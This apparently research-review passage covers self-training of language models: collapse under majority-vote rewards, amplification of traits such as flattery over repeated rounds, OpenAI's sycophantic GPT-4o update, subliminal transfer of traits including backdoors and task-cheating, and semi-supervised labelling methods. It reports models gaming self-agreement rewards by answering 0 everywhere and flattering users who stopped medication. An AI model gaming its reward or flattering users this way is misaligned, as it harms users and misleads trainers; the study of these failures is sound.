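*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* found that wrong answers won the majority vote much more often on harder questions, in tests on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. It calls these answers "false-popular". The paper also tested majority-vote training on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth, and a small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%.

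If false majorities drive collapse, easier problems should delay it. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose the problems either by how often the starting model solved them or by how often its answers agreed, which requires no answer key. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and accuracy was about the same as when training on all of DAPO with an answer key.

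The average reward on the easy problems quickly rose to about 0.9, so the model could earn little more reward by agreeing with itself. This may have protected the model as much as the better labels did. The researchers do not establish the cause.

The kind of pretraining matters too. Rahman and colleagues trained several small models on 1,024 problems in mathematics or science, using majority votes as labels. Only the models specialised in mathematics improved. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B got better at science at first but collapsed after about 500 updates.

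By update 846, the model was answering 0 to unrelated questions. One asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to get a certain concentration, and the model's working arrived at the right answer, 68.4 grams. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel under friction, and the working contained the correct formula. In both cases the model gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward because every sample gave the same answer.

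Unlike the model that wrote "espionage", this one could evidently still solve the problems, because its working was sound and only the last line was wrong. A trainer who read a few responses would notice this at once, but the reward depends only on the final answers.

A Llama model also got worse when trained on votes. Fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning helped, as it did in Rahman and colleagues' other tests, but it is unclear whether this prevented collapse or only postponed it.

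### A collapse with correct labels

Performance can also fall suddenly when the model doesn't generate its own labels. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems, with a reward of 1 for code that a grading program accepted and 0 otherwise. The share of attempts that passed rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 updates, then dropped almost to zero by update 200.

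That was a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared in a series of shorter ones, with ten stretches of 20 updates each, in 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models across five seeds. A new run started from update 50 of the long run ended at 81%, while one started from update 150 ended at 0%.

Passing the tests was both the reward and the measure of success, so the two fell together. This is not training collapse in the strict sense, because the model hadn't found a way to earn rewards for bad code. Lin suggests that training narrowed the model's output to brittle patterns and damaged its general ability to write code.

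A KL penalty didn't help. In three successive runs of 50 updates, the model finished at 6%, 75% and 22% without a penalty, and at 7%, 10% and 8% with one. Lin argues that the penalty kept the model close to an already damaged version of itself, but that can't explain the first run, which started from an undamaged model. Switching from plain REINFORCE to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score at the end of the ten stretches from 11.8% to 20.7%. Under both algorithms, the score still fell about 17 points from its peak in each stretch.

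The scores at individual updates are probably noisy. In the 50-update runs, the model peaked at 94% to 100%, which seems implausibly high for a small model on competitive programming. The fall to near zero is harder to explain as noise.

Lin's results are a reason to compare every self-training run with one that uses true labels and the same settings. Shafayat and colleagues made this comparison, and their model kept improving with true labels, so the votes probably caused the collapse in their experiments.

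### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that collapse is a basic limitation of intrinsic rewards, and that the choice of method affects only when it happens. Their evidence for large training sets is good, since they tested five rewards and many settings. But most of that work used one 1.7-billion-parameter model and one set of problems.

One model in the paper's comparison may be an exception. When majority votes set the rewards on DAPO, almost none of the rewards were correct by update 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by update 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For another Qwen model of similar size, trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, more than 80% of the rewards remained correct throughout the run.

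He et al. propose using the time a model takes to collapse as a quick test of how much it would gain from training with true labels. They count a model as collapsed at the update where fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Across seven models, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, this took from 14 to 195 updates, and models that lasted longer tended to gain more from true labels. Checking whether rewards are correct requires an answer key, although they say the test doesn't need one.

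Several methods seem to avoid collapse, but their tests may have been too short.

| Test with majority votes | Updates | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, all of DAPO | 1,200 | Yes, after a peak at 400–600 |
| Shafayat and colleagues, easiest third of DAPO | About 1,090 | No |
| Shafayat and colleagues, older AIME problems | About 570 | No |
| He and colleagues, DAPO, most stable settings | About 1,000 | Yes |
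| He and colleagues, 32 or 128 problems | 600 | No |
| Rahman and colleagues, science, Qwen2.5-3B | At least 846 | Yes, after about 500 |

The figures of 1,090 and 570 are calculated from the number of passes, with 16 problems per update. Updates aren't fully comparable between studies, because He and colleagues used about four times as many problems in each update on DAPO.

The run on older AIME problems ended at about the point where the model trained on DAPO peaked, so it can't rule out a later collapse. The test on easy problems ran about twice as long and is better evidence of a delay, but Shafayat and colleagues say that longer training could still end in collapse.

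The runs on 32 or 128 problems were also short, but they seem likely to stay stable, because the votes stop changing the model once all its samples agree. On a large set, the samples keep disagreeing on new problems, so training keeps pushing the model towards giving the same answer to every problem.

Another option is to stop updating the labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem once, stored the winning answers, and trained on those. Training was much more stable than when the model voted again at every update, and accuracy was about as high. A model that always gives the same answer earns little reward, because that answer matches few of the stored labels. The model can still learn wrong labels, but it can't create new ones by agreeing with itself. A frozen copy that scores confidence doesn't give the same protection, because many kinds of text can raise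 its score. Zhao and colleagues found that their model learned to exploit such a copy.

The method used to train on the votes also matters. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, Kulkarni (2025) trained a small Qwen model to read product photographs and fill in details such as the type of lock on a suitcase. The model answered each question seven times, and an answer became the label if it appeared more than half the time. Kulkarni compared fine-tuning on the winning answers with direct preference optimization on pairs of winning and losing answers. Accuracy before this training was 75.1%.

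| Unlabelled product listings | Accuracy after fine-tuning on winners (%) | Accuracy after preferring winners to losers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.5 | 81.6 |
| 2,000 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| 3,000 | 73.0 | 84.0 |
| 4,000 | 73.1 | 85.2 |
| 5,000 | 66.0 | 85.7 |

Both methods used votes and the same threshold, but more data hurt one and helped the other. Kulkarni suspects that the small model's answers were too similar, so fine-tuning on them concentrated its probability on a few phrases and reinforced its early mistakes. The experiment shows that wrong votes don't necessarily do more harm as the data grows, but not what would happen over a thousand updates.

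A trainer without labels can detect some collapses. A sudden jump in the reward is a warning, and the same answer to dozens of unrelated problems is easy to spot. The AIME 2025 failure would be much harder to notice, because agreement also rises towards 100% when training succeeds.

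## Whether traits and biases grow over repeated rounds

A chatbot's character can change over several rounds of self-training even if its accuracy doesn't. Suppose a chatbot flatters 10% of the users who show it a weak short story. The trainer fine-tunes the next version on the chatbot's replies and repeats the process. After five rounds, the share might still be 10% (persistence), or it might have fallen to 2% (decay) or risen to 60% (trait amplification).

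Model collapse, the loss of variety and rare cases over successive models, can happen without any trait growing stronger. For instance, every critique of a story might start to use the same few phrases.

### Why repeated learning might amplify a bias

The main theoretical argument comes from iterated learning, which cognitive scientists developed to study how languages evolve. Each learner studies examples from the previous learner, then produces examples for the next. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this to language models. Their learner starts with a prior belief $P_0(h)$ in each hypothesis $h$, such as "replies should flatter", and updates it after seeing data $d$:

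$$P(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\, P_0(h)$$

The learner then adopts the most probable hypothesis and produces new data from it.

An invented example shows how a slight preference can grow. A flattering writer flatters in 80% of replies and a frank writer in 20%. Every learner starts with a 60% belief that flattery is the right habit, reads two of its predecessor's replies, and adopts whichever habit now seems more probable. If only one of the replies flatters, the evidence is balanced and the learner chooses flattery because of its initial belief. A learner therefore becomes frank only after reading two frank replies, which a flattering predecessor writes 4% of the time and a frank one 64% of the time. Over many generations, 90% of learners are flatterers, although each started with only a 60% belief in flattery.

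The growth occurs because each learner always adopts the habit it considers more probable. If each learner instead picks a habit at random, with the probability it assigns to that habit, the long-run share of flatterers is exactly 60%. This is the classic result for such chains, which *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) summarises as convergence to the learners' prior. Such a chain reveals the learners' existing bias without amplifying it.

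Ren and colleagues make the stronger claim that belief eventually settles entirely on one hypothesis that the prior favours. As stated, this can't hold for every chain. In the example, the chain never settles because even a flattering writer sometimes produces two frank replies.

Their experiments do show biases growing. In one, language models worked out from examples which objects switch on a light, then wrote new examples for the next round. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made the models more likely to conclude that the screen doesn't switch on the light. The researchers tried six prompts that encouraged this mistake to different degrees, and when the other evidence was weak, five of them led to near certainty within a few rounds. The models learned only from examples in their prompts, so their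 parameters never changed.

Ren and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B by direct preference optimization (DPO) over several rounds, with another language model ranking its responses by helpfulness. The responses kept getting longer, and instructing the judge to favour concise answers slowed the growth. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so the judge's bias may explain the growth just as well as the model's own prior does.

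### Rare words and political slant

A trainer might hope to avoid drift by restarting from the same pretrained model in every round, as STaR does. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this for ten rounds with LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each round's model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them.

Rare forms disappeared anyway, because the losses carried forward through the data. In LLaMA-2's English, irregular verb forms became 42.7% less common. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third round, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. This fits the idea that repeated learning favours simple and frequent patterns.

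Guo and colleagues tracked how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three rounds, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Ren and colleagues' theory, in which a bias only grows, doesn't predict this reversal. Discarding a random 30% of the passages made no real difference, but when a larger model chose which 70% to keep, the final score was 0.48. The researchers describe the link between fine-tuning and iterated learning as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

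Political slant can also grow. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small and very old model, on political text it had written, and its output leaned further right each time. In their simulations, a bias could grow even without sampling error, so drawing larger samples would not necessarily prevent it. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, keeping or accumulating the original data effectively reduced both the bias and model collapse. The published version instead reports that the bias persists even when model collapse is under control, which is a reason for caution about either conclusion.

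Other experiments don't show the same drift. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), which started each round from a fresh small model, the share of politically neutral tweets increased. The political effect of repeated training evidently depends on the model and the text.

### Seven traits and three kinds of training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, provide the broadest evidence that amplification is not inevitable. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each model one of seven traits: flattery, hopelessness, superstitious optimism about luck, a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", cynicism about human nature, pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment (giving reckless advice).

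To give a model a trait, the researchers trained it on a small set of examples, which produced a seed model, $M_{\text{seed}}$. The seed model then wrote training data for the next model, $M_1$, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. With $s(M)$ for that score, a run counts as amplification if:

$$\max_{j \geq 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \geq 15$$

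A trait therefore has to be at least 15 points stronger than in the seed model at some point from the fourth round on. The researchers chose 15 points to stay above the random variation in the judge's scores.

The experiments used three kinds of training. The first was fine-tuning on the previous model's replies to questions about personal dilemmas. The second was fine-tuning on free-form documents, to imitate AI-written text ending up in pretraining data. The third used DPO to train each model to prefer its predecessor's replies to those of the original model.

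| Training | Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | Original model | Traits mostly persisted or decayed |
| Chat replies, hopelessness only | Latest model | Much the same as when restarting |
| Documents | Original model | Amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| Documents, one small model | Latest model | No significant amplification |
| Preferences | Latest model | Strong growth in luck and bliss, moderate in cynicism, very little in misalignment |
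| Preferences | Original model | Mostly no amplification |

In the first two kinds of training, whether a trait grew depended on tiny details of the setup. Belief in luck grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40 replies. With 26 seed examples, the trait almost vanished by the sixth round. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant with larger samples of 250 or 1,000 replies, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

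The researchers then repeated the chat runs that had shown amplification, using new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 attempts, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, it recurred in 1 of 170.

These results conflict less with iterated learning than they seem to. If every round starts from the original model, the theory predicts a drift towards what that model already favoured. An artificial preference for mystical language should then fade, unless the original model also favoured such language. More data per round should slow the fading. In the example of flattering and frank writers, a learner abandons a flattering predecessor's habit 4% of the time after reading two replies, but only 0.6% of the time after reading ten.

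### Why preference training is different

When a model is trained by imitation, it usually copies a trait imperfectly, which weakens it. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, the model instead learns to exaggerate whatever distinguishes recent replies from older ones. If each round also starts from the latest version of the model, the exaggeration accumulates.

Suppose one round of training doubles the odds of a flattering reply. If each round trains the latest version, a model that starts at 10% reaches 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78% over five rounds. If each round restarts at 10% and has the same effect, the model ends every round at 18%. The effect could grow as the preferred replies become more flattering, but Roe and colleagues saw growth after a restart only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and that growth stopped after the second round.

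They conclude that amplification requires continual training. Their results suggest that continual training alone isn't enough, since continuing from the latest model didn't reliably amplify traits when the model only imitated its predecessor. Amplification also seems to require a preference that consistently favors the same traits.

Self-rewarding training, in which a model grades its own answers and learns to prefer the best, also starts each round from the latest version of the model. But both answers in each pair come from the same model, so a trait will grow only if the judge consistently favours it. A judge that favours its own style could therefore strengthen that style over repeated rounds.

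### How far the results generalise

The experiments were small. The preference runs used a single 4-billion-parameter model, and the largest model in any experiment had 70 billion parameters. Many of the fine-tuning runs used only a few dozen examples per round, and all the prompts were single questions. Companies train on far larger and more varied data, with several methods in sequence. The figure of 12 in 270 also depends on the traits and settings that Roe and colleagues chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often amplification happens in practice.

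The preference experiments involved no users. The researchers built the training pairs by assuming that people always prefer the newer model's replies. The results show what would happen if users had this preference, but not whether they do.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another weakness. It scored answers to only 12 questions per trait, and for the NVIDIA trait it scored general caution instead. It gave almost the highest possible score for belief in luck to a model whose replies were mostly repeated emojis, so the score may reflect surface style more than anything like a belief. The threshold also misses slow change, since a trait that grew by two points a round wouldn't count until the eighth round. A seed model that already scored above 85 could never count. The comparisons between kinds of training are more reliable than the individual scores because the same judge did all the scoring.

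Roe and colleagues suggest that amplification is partly self-limiting, because models with a very strong trait tend to become incoherent. Models with growing hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry" or similar phrases, which a developer would notice. But in the runs where flattery grew, the models stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Models in the continual preference runs also mostly stayed coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

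### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the model became more flattering. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to the document, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for flattery. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions.

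The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each apparently beneficial, may together have produced the flattery. It believes they weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more definitely that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither document reports training the same model without the ratings and comparing the two, which would settle the question.

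The incident makes it plausible that users' approval can push a deployed model towards flattery. Users in public chat logs similarly sometimes praise harmful compliance. The incident is weaker evidence about self-training over many rounds, because the ratings were labels from outside the model and OpenAI described a single update, not steady growth across several. Applying a similar reward at every update would be closer to Roe and colleagues' continual preference training.

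### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Removing flattering replies before training on the rest may not stop a model from learning to flatter. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait writes number sequences or computer code, and a "student" model trained on them picks up the trait, even after the researchers filter the data.

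A simplified calculation suggests how this can happen. The student starts with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher is the same model after a small change $\delta$ that gave it the trait. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some set of prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^\top J \delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's original change is:

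$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \delta\right) = \eta\, \|J\delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about, so learning to copy the teacher's number sequences tends to move the student somewhat towards the teacher in general, and the student may pick up the trait too. The argument applies only when both models start from the same parameters and the changes are small.

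Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models were trained on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The paper concludes that filtering by content appears insufficient, but tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly may still work. Most of the evidence comes from teachers and students that are copies of the same model.

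Self-training almost always meets that condition because the model learns from itself or a closely related model. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait can transfer without any text from the teacher. Their student trained only on its own outputs, scored by a judge with a hidden preference, and acquired that preference. The effect disappeared when they removed the difference between this judge's scores and those of another judge. They also detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but was a different model or had acquired it from different data. A trainer who uses a copy of the model as the judge may therefore pass on traits that appear nowhere in the text.

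It is still unclear how general the effect is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new tasks it tried, and presents a method that can detect and block it. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred more serious traits, including a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on tasks, but reports that this depended on the precise set-up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied 30 traits, also notes that the effect appears brittle.

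Subliminal learning is mainly a reason to expect traits to persist. A trait can pass to the next model even when the training data is filtered, but in the simple calculation the student moves towards the teacher, not beyond it. For the trait to grow, something else would have to reinforce it, such as a judge or users who reward it.

A flaw can do harm just by persisting across rounds, even if it doesn't grow. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with an AI system that rewrites its own instructions. Faulty test tasks led it to add an instruction to skip a standard security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code, even after further rounds on clean tasks. In this case the flaw was in plain text, so a person could have found and deleted it.

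### Replacing old data or adding to it

Model collapse depends heavily on whether the trainer keeps the original data. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 human-written replies, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 replies, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase. If none does, a trainer who replaces the original data with these replies loses the phrase permanently, while one who adds them to the original data keeps it.

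The same reasoning applies to larger samples. Let $p$ be the phrase's true frequency and $n$ the number of replies in each batch, where the first batch is human text and each later one comes from the latest model. Every batch adds a random error with a variance of about $p(1-p)/n$. With replacement, these errors pile up, so after $T$ batches the variance is approximately:

$$\frac{T\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

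When the trainer keeps everything, batch $t$ makes up only $1/t$ of the data, so it contributes $1/t^2$ as much variance:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{t^2} \;<\; 1.65\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

After 100 batches of 100,000 replies each, the typical error is about 0.1 percentage points if each batch replaces the earlier data, which is as large as the phrase's true frequency of 0.1%. If the trainer accumulates the data instead, the error is about 0.013 points, and further batches hardly increase it. Real models also make systematic errors, which this calculation leaves out, and accumulating data may not remove them.

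More general theory supports the contrast. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a model that learns bell-shaped distributions must collapse if all its real data is replaced with its own outputs, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes continuing to use human data as the standard remedy.

Other work sounds much more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. It also recommends mixing synthetic data with real data instead of replacing the real data, and says that accumulating data carefully can avoid catastrophic outcomes.

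Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Guo and colleagues mention a review that found eight definitions. Under one common definition, a model gets worse each round until it is useless, and accumulation can often prevent this. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of real data, even if it keeps improving. The stricter comparison may not matter much to a trainer who has no more human data.

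Chat logs complicate the choice because the users' messages are mostly human but the replies come from models. New logs bring new questions, which partly renew the variety in the users' messages. Keeping the old replies preserves their variety, but also the traits of the models that wrote them. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines two of the safeguards, accumulating data over the rounds and restarting from the same base model each time. It also uses a strong labeller to supply verified answers to the new questions, so its training data contains information that the model being trained did not produce.

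## What a few true labels or an outside check add

A trainer needs information from outside the model to tell whether its answers are right. Keeping old data and restarting from a base model can limit how far self-training drifts, but they don't provide this information. There is usually little of it available. A trainer may have a few hundred labels alongside a large unlabelled set, or a program that can check some of the answers.

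### Four uses for 500 labels

If a trainer has 500 labelled questions and 50,000 unlabelled ones, the obvious use of the 500 is to train on them. Arazo and colleagues did this with pictures, including at least a set number of labelled ones in every batch.

The trainer can also use the labels to decide which pseudo-labels to trust. If the model's majority votes are right on 95% of the labelled questions where most samples agree, but on only 50% of the others, it makes sense to train only on votes where most samples agree.

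Labels can also show a trainer when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on votes, and it collapsed while its reward rose. A trainer who tested each saved version on labelled questions would have seen the collapse.

Finally, the trainer can use labels to measure how good the model is and whether another round still helps. This requires labels that the trainer hasn't used for anything else. A model may have memorised the questions it trained on, and if the trainer picks the best of 20 versions using 100 questions, the winner's score is partly luck. Even an untouched set of 100 questions gives only a rough estimate. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so the trainer can notice a collapse but can't compare two similar versions.

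### SemiEvol

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *SEMIEVOL*, combined labelled and unlabelled questions in one procedure for fine-tuning language models:

1. Fine-tune the model on the labelled questions.
2. For each unlabelled question, find the three most similar labelled ones and put them in the prompt.
3. Have four differently configured models answer the question. The fine-tuned model then reads their answers and settles on one.
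4. Compute how uncertain the fine-tuned model is about that answer, and keep the half of the answers with the lowest uncertainty.
5. Fine-tune the model again on the answers kept.

The labels influence how the model answers the unlabelled questions, through its parameters in step 1 and through the prompt in step 2. Step 4 measures uncertainty with the sequence-level entropy reward, with its sign reversed, and uses the result as a filter.

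For each of seven sets of questions, Luo and colleagues used 20% with labels, hid the answers to another 60%, and kept 20% for testing. These are four of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Labels only | SemiEvol |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.4 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 47.1 | 49.8 | 54.3 |
| USMLE (medical exams) | 70.2 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
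| ConvFinQA (financial calculations) | 51.1 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

SemiEvol beat training on the labels alone on all seven datasets, and did so again with GPT-4o-mini. But the paper measures improvement over the untrained model, so its figures include the gain from the labels. On ConvFinQA, it reports that SemiEvol cut errors by 66.5%, but training on the labels alone cut them by 61.8%. The unlabelled questions contributed most on MMLU-Pro, where leaving out the first fine-tuning lowered the score by 2.2 points and leaving out the uncertainty filter lowered it by only 0.8.

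Accuracy on MMLU-Pro also rose with more unlabelled data, from 50.8% with half as many unlabelled questions as labelled ones to 54.3% with three times as many. Luo and colleagues did not train a model with the true answers to the unlabelled questions, so their results don't show how much the missing labels lowered accuracy.

### Adding labels to reinforcement learning

Newer work applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a response earns a reward for matching the answer key if there is one, and for matching the majority vote if there isn't. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, found that this hardly helps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests:

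| Training questions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best of four intrinsic rewards | 38.3 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 with majority votes | 39.2 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 filtered by TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 |

Training on 1,000 labelled questions worked better than training on 45,000 unlabelled ones, and adding 3,000 unlabelled questions with unfiltered voted answers gave no further gain. TraPO, the researchers' method, filters the voted answers by their history. In each pass through the data, it records the share of responses to each question that match the label or, if there is no label, the voted answer. It then trains on an unlabelled question only if this share has changed over time in much the same way as on the labelled questions.

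This filter can fail because agreement also rises when the model is converging on a wrong answer. In the coat example, the share of samples giving the wrong answer rose from 44% to 75%, then 94%, then 100%. Agreement could rise in almost the same way on a labelled question that the model was learning to answer correctly, so TraPO might well accept the coat question.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, instead used the network's internal activations to choose which votes to accept. They first trained on labelled questions only, until right and wrong responses produced recognisably different activations. They then accepted a vote if the activations for the winning responses resembled those for right responses and the activations for the other responses resembled those for wrong ones. In their tests, 89.5% of the votes that GeoMin accepted were right, and it accepted 88.5% of all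 the right votes. For TraPO, the figures were 81.8% and 12.3%.

With labels for 10% of the questions, GeoMin brought Qwen3-8B-Base to an average accuracy of 47.9%, against 46.7% for ordinary training with every label. This doesn't show that pseudo-labels are better than labels, because GeoMin also gives triple weight to labelled questions whose right and wrong responses are hard to tell apart, which the fully labelled run didn't do. When the researchers left out the unlabelled questions, accuracy fell by 1.7 points to about 46.2%, so GeoMin nearly matched the fully labelled run with a tenth of the labels and no pseudo-labels.

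*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network that uses labelled responses to similar questions to predict whether a response is right. With labels for 20% of the questions and the network's predictions for the rest, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 77.0% over ten sets of questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It averaged 75.7% with the labelled questions alone and 79.1% with every label. A version that treated the model's most confident answers as correct scored 72.6%, worse than ignoring the unlabelled questions.

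The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 62.7% to 68.1%, but most of that gain seems to have had little to do with which responses were right. When the researchers made the rewards random by flipping each predicted reward with a probability of 50%, the average fell by only about one point. Shao and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in another Qwen model.

Other methods use a classifier or a judge. According to *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), filtering a model's reasoning with a small classifier trained on a few labels matched the accuracy of using 10 to 15 times as many labels. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask a stronger model whether a solution is correct and base the reward on its probabilities for "yes" and "no". They report that true answers on the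 labelled questions helped keep this reward stable. Models with under a billion parameters scored 5 to 10 points higher than when trained with the labelled questions alone, but much of the new information came from the judge.

### Choosing which questions to label

These methods start with a fixed set of labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, let the trainer choose which questions to label during training. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update. If $A_g$ is the training score of response $g$ with the true answer, and $\tilde{A}_g$ is its score with the majority vote, the value is:

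$$s = \sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G} \left(A_g - \tilde{A}_g\right)^2}$$

The scores for each question are divided by their standard deviation, as is usual in GRPO. The table applies the formula to the restaurant question, the coat question as the wrong answer becomes more common, and a question the model never gets right. Each has 16 samples.

| Question | Samples for the majority answer | Samples for the right answer | Value of a label |
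|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 9 (right) | 9 | 0 |
| Coat, early | 7 (wrong) | 5 | 7.1 |
| Coat, later | 12 (wrong) | 2 | 7.3 |
| Coat, later still | 15 (wrong) | 1 | 8.0 |
| Coat, at the end | 16 (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| Never right | 7 (wrong) | 0 | 4.0 |

A true label helps most when the model is confidently wrong but still sometimes right. If 15 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer, a majority vote rewards those 15 instead of the right one, the opposite of what a true label would do. Once all 16 samples give the same wrong answer, the label adds nothing to this kind of training, because every response earns the same reward with or without it. The trainer would have to teach the answer another way, for example by rationalization.

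The trainer can't compute this value before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues predict it. Their method, CARE, does the following with each batch:

1. The model writes eight responses to each question and takes a vote.
2. A small classifier estimates whether each vote is right. It uses the model's internal activations, the lengths of the responses and how the answers are distributed.
3. CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable, usually a quarter of the batch, and gives less weight to the doubtful ones among them.
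4. For the other questions, a second classifier predicts how many of the responses that lost the vote are right, which gives an expected value for each label.
5. The trainer buys labels for the most valuable 20% of the batch and discards the remaining questions.
6. The new labels train both the model and the classifiers.

Wang and colleagues tested this on DAPO, the set of competition problems where other researchers had seen collapse. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

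| Labels used in training (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by their true value | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 88% of the gap between votes and full labelling for the largest model, but only 55% for the middle one. Labels chosen at random made almost no difference.

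CARE beat even a method that was given the true value of every label, probably because CARE discarded about half the questions while the other methods trained on all the remaining votes, including wrong ones. Random labelling also did better when the researchers dropped the votes and trained on the labelled questions alone, so much of CARE's advantage may come from discarding questions.

A fifth of DAPO is about 3,480 labels in each of two passes through the data, which isn't a small budget in absolute terms. The labels were also certain because they came from an answer key.

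### Checks that a machine can run

An external check tests an output without relying on the model's judgment. For the sorting function, a trainer can run the code on a few lists and compare the results with the correct ones. This check can miss bugs that the tests don't cover. If no test list contains a repeated number, a function that deletes repeats would pass, and training would reward the bug.

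A proof checker such as Lean is much stricter, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. But it checks a formal statement, and someone has to translate the question into that statement. If the statement requires only that a sorting function's output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it. The statement must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

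*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* combines checks with voting. A language model turns the reasoning in each response into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the response's answer, the response counts as several votes. With $v_i = 1$ for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails, the chosen answer is:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i \big(1 + (\omega - 1)\,v_i\big)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

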